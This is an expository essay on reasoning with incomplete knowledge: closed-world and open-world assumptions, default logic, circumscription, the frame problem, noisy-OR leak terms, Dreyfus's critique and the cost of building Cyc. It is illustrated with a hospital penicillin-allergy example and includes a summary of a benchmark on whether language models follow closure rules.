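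If the engineer closes the world, the system clears everyone without a recorded allergy for penicillin. That is 10,000 − 850 = 9,150 patients, including 150 who are allergic. If the engineer leaves the world open, the system clears nobody, because it never finds a fact stating that a patient is not allergic. It harms no allergic patient, but 9,000 people who could safely take penicillin go without it.

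The closed-world assumption causes 150 wrong clearances, and the open-world assumption causes 9,000 needless refusals. The closed-world assumption does less harm overall if a wrong clearance is less than 60 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be true if a wrong clearance causes a mild rash, but almost certainly not if it causes a fatal reaction.

A patient with an infection still needs treatment when a penicillin allergy is "unknown", and withholding penicillin amounts to acting as if the patient were allergic. A system that must act therefore needs some closure (a way to treat unknown facts as true or false), whether the engineer writes it into the logic or leaves it to whatever happens when the program returns no answer.

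The system can also ask for the missing fact, as MYCIN did. Suppose a nurse spends two minutes asking each of the 9,150 patients with blank files about allergies. If nine in ten of the 150 patients with unrecorded allergies remember them, 135 will report them and 15 will not. If 5 percent of the 9,000 patients without an allergy wrongly believe they have one, another 450 will report an allergy. The system then clears 8,565 patients, 15 of them wrongly. The questions take 305 hours of nursing time, and patients who arrive unconscious cannot answer them.

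Local closure can reduce the number of questions the nurse has to ask. For example, the engineer could treat allergy records as complete only for the 6,000 patients whose allergies a pharmacist has already checked, rather than for all patients. If 600 of these patients are allergic and the files record allergies for 590 of them, the system clears the other 5,410 checked patients without a question, 10 of them wrongly. The nurse then has to ask only the remaining 3,740 patients with blank files.

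| Policy | Cleared | Cleared wrongly | Refused needlessly | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the world | 9,150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Ask every patient with a blank file | 8,565 | 15 | 450 | 9,150 |
| Close for checked patients, ask the rest | 8,844 | 24 | 180 | 3,740 |

The last policy looks attractive, although the table omits the pharmacist's earlier work. Its safety depends on the number of allergies missing from the checked files, here 10, which nobody can find by reasoning over the knowledge base. The hospital would have to audit its records. If it interviewed and tested 200 randomly chosen patients from the 9,150 with blank files, it should expect to find about three who are allergic. That is enough to show that reading a blank as "no allergy" is unsafe, but too few for a precise estimate.

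### Default rules

The closed-world assumption is one kind of default rule, a rule that follows the pattern Reiter words as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume ...". For example, most birds fly, but penguins and ostriches do not. An engineer could write an ordinary rule that lists the exceptions, but to conclude that a bird named Tweety flies, the engine would then have to prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. It can't prove this if the knowledge base contains only the fact that Tweety is a bird.

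Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, made the pattern into a formal logic. A default rule in this logic has three parts, and one for allergies would be

patient(x) : ¬allergic(x) / ¬allergic(x)

The engine must already have established the part before the colon, and the middle part must be consistent with everything the engine accepts. If both conditions hold, the engine may add the last part. This lets it assume that a patient is not allergic unless it can infer otherwise.

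Such conclusions are provisional, since a newly entered allergy can overturn them. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic because, unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can remove an old conclusion. If Reiter's travel program has planned a whole trip from Palo Alto and the traveller turns out to start from Los Angeles, the program has to redo the first leg and perhaps the last, but not the hotels in between. To find the affected parts, it must have stored which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

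Defaults can also conflict. Suppose two specialists contribute one rule each:

- A patient who reports a childhood reaction to penicillin is normally allergic.
- A patient who has recently taken penicillin without a reaction is normally not allergic.

When a patient meets the conditions of both rules, the result depends on which rule the engine applies first. If it applies the childhood rule first, it accepts "allergic", which blocks the recent-use rule because that rule's conclusion would be a contradiction. If it applies the recent-use rule first, it accepts "not allergic", which blocks the childhood rule. Default logic counts both resulting sets of beliefs, called extensions, as legitimate.

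An engine that uses the first extension it finds may prescribe or withhold penicillin depending on the order in which the rules were entered. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter called such order-dependence "clearly unacceptable". A more careful engine accepts only what holds in every extension, which leaves this patient's allergy unknown. Cyc's preference for the more specific rule would not help, because neither description is a special case of the other. Most doctors would probably give more weight to the recent evidence, but an engineer has to notice the conflict and write that priority into the knowledge base.

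### Circumscription

John McCarthy, who also wanted programs to reason with common sense, published a different method in 1980. Circumscribing a property means assuming that no more things have it than the facts require. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, presents this as a formal version of the way people jump to the conclusion that the cases they can identify are the only ones. If A(P) stands for all the facts about a property P, the circumscribed version is

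A(P) ∧ ¬∃p (A(p) ∧ p ⊊ P)

where ∃ means "there is" and p ⊊ P means that p covers only some of the things that P covers. The formula states that the facts are true of P and would not be true of any smaller p.

The methods differ in how they handle a statement of the form "P(a) or P(b)", such as "blood sample a or blood sample b is contaminated", where both may be. The closed-world assumption produces a contradiction. A default rule that each sample is normally clean produces two extensions, one in which only a is contaminated and one in which only b is. Circumscription concludes that exactly one sample is contaminated, without identifying which. This seems the most sensible result, but it is still a guess, since both samples may be contaminated.

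*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) applies circumscription mainly to abnormality. An engineer can write that a patient with nothing abnormal about them tolerates penicillin, and the engine then assumes as little abnormality as the facts permit. The method handles exceptions neatly once somebody has entered them, but until then it gives the ordinary answer. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Logic*, a program with the general rule that mammals do not fly concludes that bats do not fly, until someone enters bats as an exception.

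A default can assume the less likely case. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* describes "no-risk" defaults, which people adopt because the opposite assumption could lead to disaster, and gives the presumption of innocence as an example. The equivalent in the invented hospital would be to treat every patient as allergic unless the file shows otherwise. Given that hospital's files, this rule would clear nobody, just as the open-world assumption did. A cautious default is useful only if somebody also collects the evidence that can override it.

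### Closing a large ontology

The examples so far are tiny. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau, 2020) tries different closures on SUMO, a general ontology. The version used had 2,169 classes, or about 4.7 million ordered pairs of classes. For up to 28 percent of the pairs, it could not be inferred whether the two classes were disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both. One such question was whether a sandwich could be a sentient agent.

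Álvez and colleagues made two closed versions of the ontology. In both, they assumed that one class was not a subclass of another unless the ontology implied it. They treated every undetermined pair of classes as disjoint in one version and as overlapping in the other. They then gave an automated theorem prover 14,324 questions derived from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. For each question, the prover had up to 300 seconds to prove the expected answer and up to 300 to prove its negation.

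One question was whether some water is a beverage. The expected answer was yes, since WordNet lists drinking water as a kind of beverage. The original ontology gave no answer. The version that treated undetermined pairs as disjoint implied that no water is a beverage, while the version that treated them as overlapping gave the expected answer.

| Version of SUMO | Questions settled | New answers that agree with WordNet | New answers that contradict it |
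|---|---|---|---|
| Original, open | 7,285 | | |
| Undetermined pairs disjoint | 9,781 | 412 | 2,724 |
| Undetermined pairs overlapping | 9,498 | 2,684 | 133 |

The prover ran out of time on several hundred questions that it had settled before, so the new answers can't just be added to the original total.

Álvez and colleagues report that closing the world improved the ontology's competency by more than 50 percent. That figure combines answers from different versions, which no single system could use together because the closed versions contradict each other. The best single version, the one with disjoint pairs, settled 34 percent more questions than the original. By WordNet's standard, 2,724 of its new answers (87 percent) were wrong and 412 were right. In a medical system, the harm from the wrong answers would outweigh the benefit of the right ones.

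The overlapping version did far better, with 95 percent of its new answers in agreement, probably in part because of the questions used. Nearly four in five questions came from pairs in which one word names a kind of the other, so assuming that classes overlap was likely to suit them. For opposites, it can be right to assume that classes are disjoint. In the ontology, melting and freezing must be disjoint, while beverages and compound substances must overlap.

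Álvez and colleagues suggest consulting WordNet to decide which assumption to make for each pair. This is sensible, but the missing knowledge then comes from WordNet, and the closure experiments only help to locate the gaps.

### Whether language models follow a closure rule

Language models now read incomplete records too, and users may need to tell them what a missing entry means. ClosureBench tests whether models follow such an instruction. In one example, a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the prompt contains no information about its approval. Asked whether Service F may go into production, a model should answer "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under local closure, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists permission to deploy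 among the complete relations.

Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios from templates in eight fields, including hospital access and finance, and made three versions of each, for a total of 960 items. The versions have the same facts, rules and question but differ in the closure rule, which the prompt states in full. In 128 scenarios the answer follows from the facts, so the closure rule makes no difference. The other 192 test whether a model applies the closure rule, and a model passes a scenario only if it answers all three versions correctly.

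This strict scoring is necessary because ordinary accuracy is misleading here. A program that treats every missing fact as false, whatever the prompt says, gets 70 percent of the 960 items right but passes none of the 192 scenarios. The table gives the models' average percentages over three runs. Its last two columns cover the items with local closure.

| Model | All items | Scenarios passed | Should answer "false" | Should answer "unknown" |
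|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

Four of the models never treated a relation as closed when the prompt had left it open. Three of those four often failed to treat a relation as closed when the prompt had declared it complete, usually by answering "unknown". Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite fault, with models answering when they should have abstained, but their questions did not list "unknown" as an option with a rule for using it.

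In a second test, the models had to approve a request, deny it, or ask for more information. When the records justified a denial, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21 to 23 percent of the time, and Llama 4 Scout did so 46 percent of the time. In a hospital, such errors would waste the nurse's time on patients whose files were already complete.

A third test, with more worrying results, divided the evidence between a source that was complete for certain relations and one that was only partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a missing entry in the partial source as "false" in 30 percent of the cases where it should have left the matter open. The danger depends on the relation. Treating a missing approval as "not approved" does little harm because it only keeps the software out of production, but treating a missing allergy as "not allergic" could result in a patient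 getting a drug they are allergic to.

Some models also had trouble when the list of complete relations changed during a conversation. All the models handled the change from an open world to a closed one almost perfectly. But when a shorter list replaced the full one and still included the relation in question, Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97 percent of the time, Mistral Medium did so 33 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

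An inference engine would score 100 percent on the main test, because Belardinelli and colleagues used such a procedure to produce the correct answers. This is a real but narrow advantage of hand-built reasoning, because the engine can use only facts that somebody has already put into its notation. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that a learned system can also follow these rules. The test included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is among the strongest systems. It also used template sentences with explicit rules, whereas a real hospital file seldom comes with a statement of which entries are complete.

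### The vocabulary stays closed

These methods apply only to statements that the ontology can express. With 10,000 patients and four terms that apply to them, a prescribing system has 40,000 possible ground atoms. None of them means that the penicillin is spoiled, so the open-world assumption did not help when the refrigerator failed.

Databases usually also assume that the individuals they list are the only ones that exist, which Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls the domain closure assumption. An engineer can relax this assumption. In first-order logic, one can state that some drug caused a patient's reaction without naming the drug, and the engine can reason about that unnamed drug. But one cannot state in the same way that something of an undefined kind has happened, because every statement has to use a term from the vocabulary.

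The closed versions of SUMO show how an omitted category can become a false statement. The ontology lists two direct subclasses of blood cell, red and white. Álvez and colleagues closed the subclass relation by adding a rule that any subclass of blood cell is either blood cell itself or falls under one of these two. Biology textbooks usually list platelets as a third kind. If someone adds a class for platelets under blood cell, the engine has to place it under red or white cells, or the knowledge base becomes inconsistent, until an engineer rewrites the rule. In the open version, the new class causes no conflict, but a person still has to add it.

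McCarthy's abnormality condition partly solves this problem. If the rule recommends penicillin only when nothing about the prescription is abnormal, a nurse who finds the refrigerator warm can mark the prescription as abnormal, and the system will withhold the drug even though its ontology has no term for storage. If no one marks the prescription, the engine assumes that nothing is abnormal, so engineers must still list what can go wrong.

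Another option is to give up the fixed vocabulary. Nickel and colleagues describe knowledge bases that take their relations directly from phrases in text, so anything people write about can have an entry. But the program cannot determine whether "born in" and "place of birth" mean the same thing. A hospital that stored its notes this way could record "fridge failed overnight" the first time it happened, but no rule about penicillin would include that phrase.

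## Can the conditions for a safe action be written down in full?

After the refrigerator failure, the hospital's engineers could prevent a second accident of the same kind by adding a term for storage and a rule that the system recommends penicillin only if the drug has stayed cold. But the next bottle may carry the wrong label, or the delivery van may have stood in the sun. A system that recommends actions relies on all such conditions, and it also has to predict what each action will change and what it will leave unchanged.

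### Preconditions, consequences and what stays the same

Researchers call the difficulty of listing all of an action's preconditions the qualification problem. McCarthy identified it in 1977 in connection with an old puzzle, which he describes in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his paper on circumscription. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. People who try the puzzle assume that the boat has oars and does not leak. A program that has to prove that the boat will get across needs these conditions stated explicitly, and the list has no obvious end. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, quote McCarthy's condition for a diesel boat, that no passing hawk has dropped a cow turd squarely onto its exhaust stack. His better-known example is that a car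 will not start if there is a potato in the tailpipe.

People can ignore such possibilities in a puzzle because, as Schubert (1994) points out in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, listeners can rely on the convention that a narrator withholds nothing relevant. If Joe loads a gun and later fires it, and the narrator doesn't mention that he unloaded it in between, then he didn't. Nobody guarantees that a description of a hospital includes everything relevant.

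Ginsberg and Smith find three separate difficulties in the qualification problem. The ontology may have no terms for some of the conditions, there may be too many conditions to write down, and the program may take too long to check them all before every action. Their paper deals with the last two and sets aside conditions that the ontology cannot express, such as the one that caused the refrigerator accident.

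The ramification problem is the difficulty of specifying all of an action's indirect effects. In another of Ginsberg and Smith's examples, a robot moves a bookcase across a room. The rule for moving things gives only the bookcase's new position, but the television and the birdcage on its shelves move too. If the bookcase now stands on a ventilation duct, it blocks the duct, and if a plant is already blocking the only other duct, the room becomes stuffy. An engineer who tried to list every indirect effect of "move" would have to consider every arrangement of the furniture.

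*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) described the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action does not change. To prove that one person could reach another by telephone, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone does not imply this. For each action and each changeable fact, an engineer may need one statement that the action doesn't make the fact true and another that it doesn't make it false. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) puts the total at roughly 2 × A × F statements for A actions and F facts. A modest hospital system with 100 actions and 200 changeable facts would need about 40,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial, such as "taking a temperature does not change the patient's blood group".

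### Reiter's successor-state axiom

Reiter found a compact way to replace these statements. It uses the situation calculus, the notation that McCarthy and Hayes introduced, in which do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For each changeable fact F, the engineer writes one successor-state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

Here P(a, s) lists the conditions under which action a makes F true, and N(a, s) lists the conditions under which it makes F false. F holds after the action exactly when either the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false.

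Brachman and Levesque's example is the fact that an object is broken. If we leave out which robot is acting, the axiom is

Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∨ ∃b (a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

Suppose a robot drops a fragile cup in a room that also contains a broken lamp and an intact vase. The part about dropping is true of the cup, so the cup is broken afterwards. The lamp was already broken and the action did not repair it, so it stays broken. None of the three parts is true of the vase, and because the arrow runs in both directions, the engine can conclude that the vase is still intact without a separate rule that dropping a cup doesn't break vases.

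The hospital system would need far fewer statements this way: 200 successor-state axioms and 100 precondition statements, plus the assumption that actions with different names are different actions. The successor-state axioms stay short as long as few actions affect each fact.

To derive the axiom, however, the engineer has to assume that the listed causes are complete. Part of this assumption is

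¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → P(a, s)

which means that if F was false before the action and true after it, one of the causes in P must have been present. The same statement can be rearranged to say that if F was false and no listed cause was present, F is still false. That is exactly the kind of statement about non-change that the engineer wanted to avoid writing 40,000 times. The completeness assumption therefore does all the work of solving the frame problem.

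The penicillin shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the engineers add the term "spoiled", and the only cause of spoilage they can think of is leaving a bottle out of the refrigerator:

Spoiled(b, do(a, s)) ↔ a = leave_out(b) ∨ Spoiled(b, s)

The bottle is fresh in the evening, the refrigerator fails overnight, and in the morning a nurse fetches the bottle. Fetching the bottle does not count as leaving it out, and it was not spoiled before, so the engine proves that the penicillin is good. That conclusion is false, whereas the old system drew no conclusions about storage. In this basic form of the calculus, the refrigerator cannot fail on its own, because all changes result from named actions. Brachman and Levesque list the absence of hidden or unnamed events among its limitations.

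Reiter (1991) claimed only "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the subtitle of *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. He had proposed a different solution in 1980, a default rule that facts persist through an action. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that researchers distrusted this rule for years, until progress in logic programming and satisfiability solvers made it the basis of important applications. A system using this rule, like any default, would treat the penicillin as fresh until someone reported the refrigerator failure.

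### How often are the listed causes complete?

Schubert thinks the assumption behind successor-state axioms fails in realistically complex settings, and even in some simple ones. A robot that goes to a table may also end up next to the chair beside it, so it is false that the robot comes to be next to an object if and only if it went to that object. An engineer can still write a weaker rule, that the robot comes to be next to an object only if it went to that object or to something near it. This rule is enough to prove that a robot that stayed put has not come to be next to the door.

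Yet Schubert defends listing the possible causes of a change. If a wall can change colour only when someone paints or wallpapers it, and nobody has done either, the wall is the same colour as before. Critics object that someone might also have tiled or panelled it, so the list needs revision whenever the setting becomes richer. He replies that ordinary rules about the effects of actions have the same weakness, since a painter's paint may have dried out, and hardly anyone refuses to use those rules. He argues that absolute certainty would take "God-like omniscience", but that being in the room and seeing what happened is often enough for practical certainty.

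People can also arrange for a list to be complete. Someone who plans to repaint a room can keep everyone else out of it, and a hospital can lock the refrigerator and connect it to a second power supply. Railway engineers do something similar when they fence the track. This seems to me the best argument

 for hand-written conditions in high-stakes work, and it also shows where they are weakest: nobody can fence off a public road or choose which patients arrive in an emergency department.

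Exceptions are harder to eliminate, because they can depend on the consequences of the action itself. A common method groups all exceptions to an action under one term, "disabled", which the engine assumes to be false by default. Ginsberg and Smith test this method on toy blocks. A robot cannot move block A to a place that block B occupies, so the engineer writes that an occupied destination disables the move. But if a rod connects the two blocks, B moves out of the way as A arrives, and the rule needs an exception. If a third block stands behind B, B cannot move, and the exception needs its own exception.

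Ginsberg and Smith replace these exceptions with general constraints, such as "no two objects are in the same place". The program works out an action's result and rejects the action if that result violates a constraint. One constraint can cover many exceptions. For example, "an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust" applies to the potato, a rag or packed snow. They report that checking an action this way takes almost no extra time when nothing is wrong.

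The constraint alone does not determine what happens when the driver turns the key. The engine may fail to start, or it may start and blow the potato out, and both outcomes satisfy the constraint. A potato in the exhaust nozzle of a space shuttle would surely not stop the launch. An engineer therefore has to state which constraints can prevent which actions. This requires knowing about exhausts, but the engineer no longer has to think of potatoes in particular.

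### Leaving room for unlisted causes

Another reply is to admit that the list is incomplete and put a number on the rest. Schubert, who otherwise keeps to ordinary logic, suggests a probabilistic approach to one version of the potato problem. A standard way of allowing for unlisted causes is the noisy-OR model with a leak term. Each listed cause has a strength, the probability that it produces the effect when it is present, and the causes act independently. The leak is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. The model combines them as

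P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ (1 − strengthᵢ)

where ∏ means the product over all the causes that are present. Each factor is the probability that one cause fails to produce the effect, so the product is the probability that they all fail.

Suppose the effect is that a course of penicillin fails to cure the patient. The only listed cause, missing most of the doses, has a strength of 0.8, and the leak is 0.01. The probability of failure is then 0.01 for a patient who takes every dose and 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.802 for one who misses most of them.

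This improves on a successor-state axiom because the model does not treat recovery as certain for a patient who takes every dose. But the 0.01 has to be estimated. The hospital might have found that 10 of 1,000 patients who took every dose were not cured, for reasons nobody established. The leak then measures how often unlisted causes prevented a cure while the hospital was collecting those records. It contains no information about a cause that was absent then, so after the refrigerator fails, the true probability that a patient won't be cured may be close to 1 while the model still gives 0.01.

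The model can also point to the wrong cause. If one patient in ten misses most doses, the overall probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.802 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0892, and missed doses account for 90 percent of it. A doctor who uses the model to find out why a patient is still ill will therefore conclude that the patient probably skipped the medicine. If the medicine was in fact spoiled by a faulty refrigerator, the doctor may lecture the patient about missed doses and supply a second bottle from the same refrigerator.

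A run of failures would reveal that something had changed. Under the model, three or more failures among 50 patients who took every dose would occur only about 1.4 percent of the time, so three failures would be a reason to investigate. But the doctor could not tell from the leak what to do, because it combines causes that call for different actions into one number. The patients need fresh bottles if theirs have spoiled, but they may need a different drug if the laboratory has mixed up its samples.

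Engineers can allow for the possibility that they have set the leak too low. Dietterich describes robust optimisation, in which an imaginary adversary may change the model's numbers within a fixed budget, and the program chooses the plan that does best under the worst changes. If the adversary may raise the leak to 0.05, the program will plan for five times as many unexplained failures. This protects against errors in quantities already in the model, but someone still has to set the budget, again relying mainly on past surprises.

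### Acting without a complete model

Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, because of the qualification and ramification problems and the amount of data that a complete model would need. Even the engineers who design the logic of a railway interlocking assume that cables are intact and train detectors work, so they have made omitted conditions rare but have not eliminated them. The conclusion therefore holds in general, but it matters much more for some applications than for others.

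This problem also affects learned systems. A learned prescriber has preconditions that nobody has written down. If every record in its training data comes from a hospital with working refrigerators, a working refrigerator is a precondition for its advice, even though no record mentions one. Dietterich notes that learning theory guarantees a system's performance only when the cases it is used on come from the same distribution as its training cases. A refrigerator failure breaks that condition, and no engineer could find the assumption by reading the system's parameters.

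Learned systems have one advantage here, because their training data reflect the effects of causes that nobody named. If one bottle in a hundred has always spoiled for some unknown reason, the records will show a slightly lower cure rate, and the learned system's predictions will reflect this. A hand-built system needs a leak term to make a similar adjustment. For frequent small disturbances, the learned system may well make better predictions.

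The remaining difference is that people can list written assumptions and check them one at a time. The successor-state axiom for spoilage is wrong, but a pharmacist can read it, see that leaving a bottle out is the only cause it lists, and ask about power cuts. The hospital can also decide how to monitor each condition that a recommendation depends on.

| Condition | How the hospital could monitor it | What could still go wrong |
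|---|---|---|
| The patient is not allergic | A nurse asks | The patient does not know |
| The bottle has stayed cold | A recording thermometer with an alarm | The bottle was warm before it arrived |
| The bottle contains penicillin | A pharmacist tests samples | The faulty bottle is not in the sample |
| The patient takes the doses | A telephone call after three days | The patient says yes out of politeness |

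The thermometer is useful because it measures a state and not its causes. It detects a warm refrigerator whether the cause is a power cut, a worn seal or a door left open, so nobody has to list those causes. Monitoring therefore makes the endless list of preconditions much shorter, provided that the many possible causes act through a few measurable states.

Trying an action to find out whether its conditions hold is safe only when a failed attempt does no harm. A driver can check for a potato in the tailpipe by turning the key, but a doctor who injects a drug to find out whether it is contaminated could injure the patient. When a treatment is irreversible, the hospital has to check the conditions beforehand, and it can check only those that someone has thought of.

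All of this monitoring would also work with a learned system, and the hospital could install the same thermometer next to a learned prescriber. Explicit rules have the advantage of showing which conditions each recommendation used. Engineers have to infer what a learned system relies on, usually by testing it under varied conditions, and they will not vary a condition they have not thought of. Explicit rules therefore make some omissions easier to find, but only if someone looks for them.

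Correcting an omission also takes work. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, calls a notation elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify a set of facts in it to account for new phenomena. Ordinary language does well by this standard when the reader has human background knowledge. A note on the refrigerator door that reads "warm overnight, don't use" is enough for a nurse. To get the same result from the prescribing system, an engineer has to add an event for the failure, revise the axiom for spoilage, and make sure the recommendation rule depends on it. McCarthy thought human-level AI would need far more elaboration tolerance than the programs of his day had.

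### Dreyfus on relevance

The nurse who reads the note also knows, without being told, that it matters for the penicillin and not for the bandages on the next shelf. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no set of rules could reproduce this ability. A program with a large store of facts has to determine which of them matter now. If it uses a rule for this, the rule will hold only in normal circumstances, so the program needs another rule to recognise those circumstances, and that rule will have exceptions too. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this regress because their bodies, skills and purposes already make some things stand out, so they do not start from a list of neutral facts.

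One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on horses. A program can weigh the usual factors, such as a horse's age and past results, but on a given day the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, which is growing near the track. Dreyfus argued that a person who happens to learn of the allergy can recognise that it matters, even if it never mattered before, though he did not claim that human gamblers know all such facts.

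*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes this kind of philosophical problem from the technical one that McCarthy and Hayes described. Reiter's axiom addresses only the technical problem. Once an engineer has decided which causes are relevant to which facts, the engine can use the axiom to infer efficiently that most facts have not changed.

Logicians can answer that defaults stop the regress. An engine can assume that an action is not disabled without first proving that the circumstances are normal. Ginsberg and Smith's method also suggests that checking for exceptions need not be slow. This is a good reply to the claim that a program would have to search through rules forever, but it doesn't answer the example of the horse. An engine given the fact "this horse is allergic to goldenrod" will do nothing with it unless a chain of rules connects allergies to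 breathing and breathing to speed. A large enough collection of everyday knowledge might contain that chain, but whether anyone can build one depends partly on cost.

Schubert's appeal to practical certainty suggests a more modest answer. A system that controls signals on a fenced railway does not have to judge the relevance of every possible fact, because its designers have made most facts irrelevant. Dreyfus could accept this, since he allowed that computers could succeed in isolated, well-defined domains. The disagreement is about settings that nobody can isolate, such as medicine.

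Told that the refrigerator failed overnight, a current language model can readily point out that the penicillin may have spoiled, although no engineer wrote a rule connecting the two. That is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's view that relevance depends on having a body and a way of life, unless the model gets its sense of relevance from the writing of people who have both. But it supports his narrower claim about rules, because machines got better at judging relevance by learning from huge amounts of text. Nobody can inspect these machines to find the conditions under which their judgement fails.

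## What does a large knowledge base cost to build, run and maintain?

Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, is the most complete attempt so far to write down everyday knowledge for a machine. In *Cyc*, a history published online in 2025, Liu estimates that the project contains about 30 million assertions (single facts or rules), took 2,000 person-years of work and cost $200 million.

### Lenat's case for common sense

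Lenat came to the idea after two of his own programs stalled. In 1976 he wrote AM, which explored mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting ideas and returned to elementary arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat saw a related weakness in expert systems, which lacked general knowledge. He liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because its user had reported reddish spots. He thought that a program with general knowledge would avoid such mistakes.

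Lenat also thought that machines could not learn this knowledge by reading, because reading requires it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. People would therefore have to enter the first million or so assertions by hand. After that, Lenat expected the program to learn the rest by reading.

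At a meeting at Stanford in 1983, Lenat and several leading AI researchers estimated that the job would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Lenat's first published plan estimated 150 person-years for his team to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles, most of them a paragraph long, at about one person-day per paragraph. The team soon realized that they needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. To understand the sentences "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened", a program has to know that the dead stay dead and that a general may mourn his enemy.

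The actual effort was in the middle of the range estimated in 1983, but the forecasts of what that effort would achieve were much too optimistic.

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc would know enough by 1995 to learn by reading | In 1995 he still had high hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 | It had about 30 million in the early 2020s |
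| 2001 | By 2011 Cyc would have learned everything people collectively know | In 2023 people still checked each assertion by hand |

One reason for these misses is that nobody knew how many assertions common sense would require. Around 1990 the team thought its first million assertions were 0.1 percent of the total, which implies a billion. In 2001 Lenat put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions. A hospital that budgets for a knowledge base has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it can't count the rules its engineers have missed.

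### Writing an assertion

Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc's staff decide what to enter. They pick a piece of text and look for places where the writer relies on the reader's common sense. One of their examples is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff member then makes the statement as general as possible while keeping it normally true, and writes it in logic. "Animals have heads" would be

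∀x (animal(x) → ∃y (head(y) ∧ part_of(y, x)))

The same sentence leads to further assertions. An animal has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal. All of these are defaults, so a two-headed calf is an exception and does not cause a contradiction.

One general rule can save the work of entering millions of separate facts. With 10,000 common kinds of living thing, there are about 50 million pairs, and for nearly every pair Cyc should know that nothing belongs to both kinds. Its staff gave it the standard biological classification and added a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. A similar assumption produced thousands of wrong answers in the SUMO ontology, but it is much safer here because biologists arrange their groups as a tree, whose separate branches do not overlap.

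Each assertion also needs a context, which Cyc's developers call a microtheory. For example, Lenat points out that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Contexts also let people leave out shared assumptions, so that assertions about 2023 don't each have to mention the year. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Liu cites researchers who found in 2010 that a trained person could easily spend several minutes choosing the right one.

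The total number of assertions is a poor guide to cost, because some take far longer to write than others. Around 1990, Lenat's team needed about 80 minutes per rule, including the time to draw out the knowledge and test the result. In a later project, an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 facts about terrorists in an hour, or one every 36 seconds at that rate. Lenat's project as a whole took 2,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours each, that is 4 million hours, or an average of 8 minutes per assertion.

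### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Expert rules can cost far more than that. PUFF's engineers spent roughly 15 hours on each of its 55 rules about lung disease. At that rate, a system with 2,500 rules would take about 19 person-years. Researchers call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because people supply rules much more slowly than computers can store and apply them.

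Part of the reason is that people cannot state everything they know. A doctor may recognise a sick patient from the doorway and be unable to explain how. Common sense is even harder to state because nobody has ever needed to. Cyc once inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

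Cyc's staff found that gap because the answer was absurd, much as PUFF's engineers found missing rules by running more cases. This method is reasonable for facts about statues, where a wrong answer does little harm. For a hospital system, engineers have to provoke the wrong answers in testing, and a wrong dose may look plausible to the person who reads the test results.

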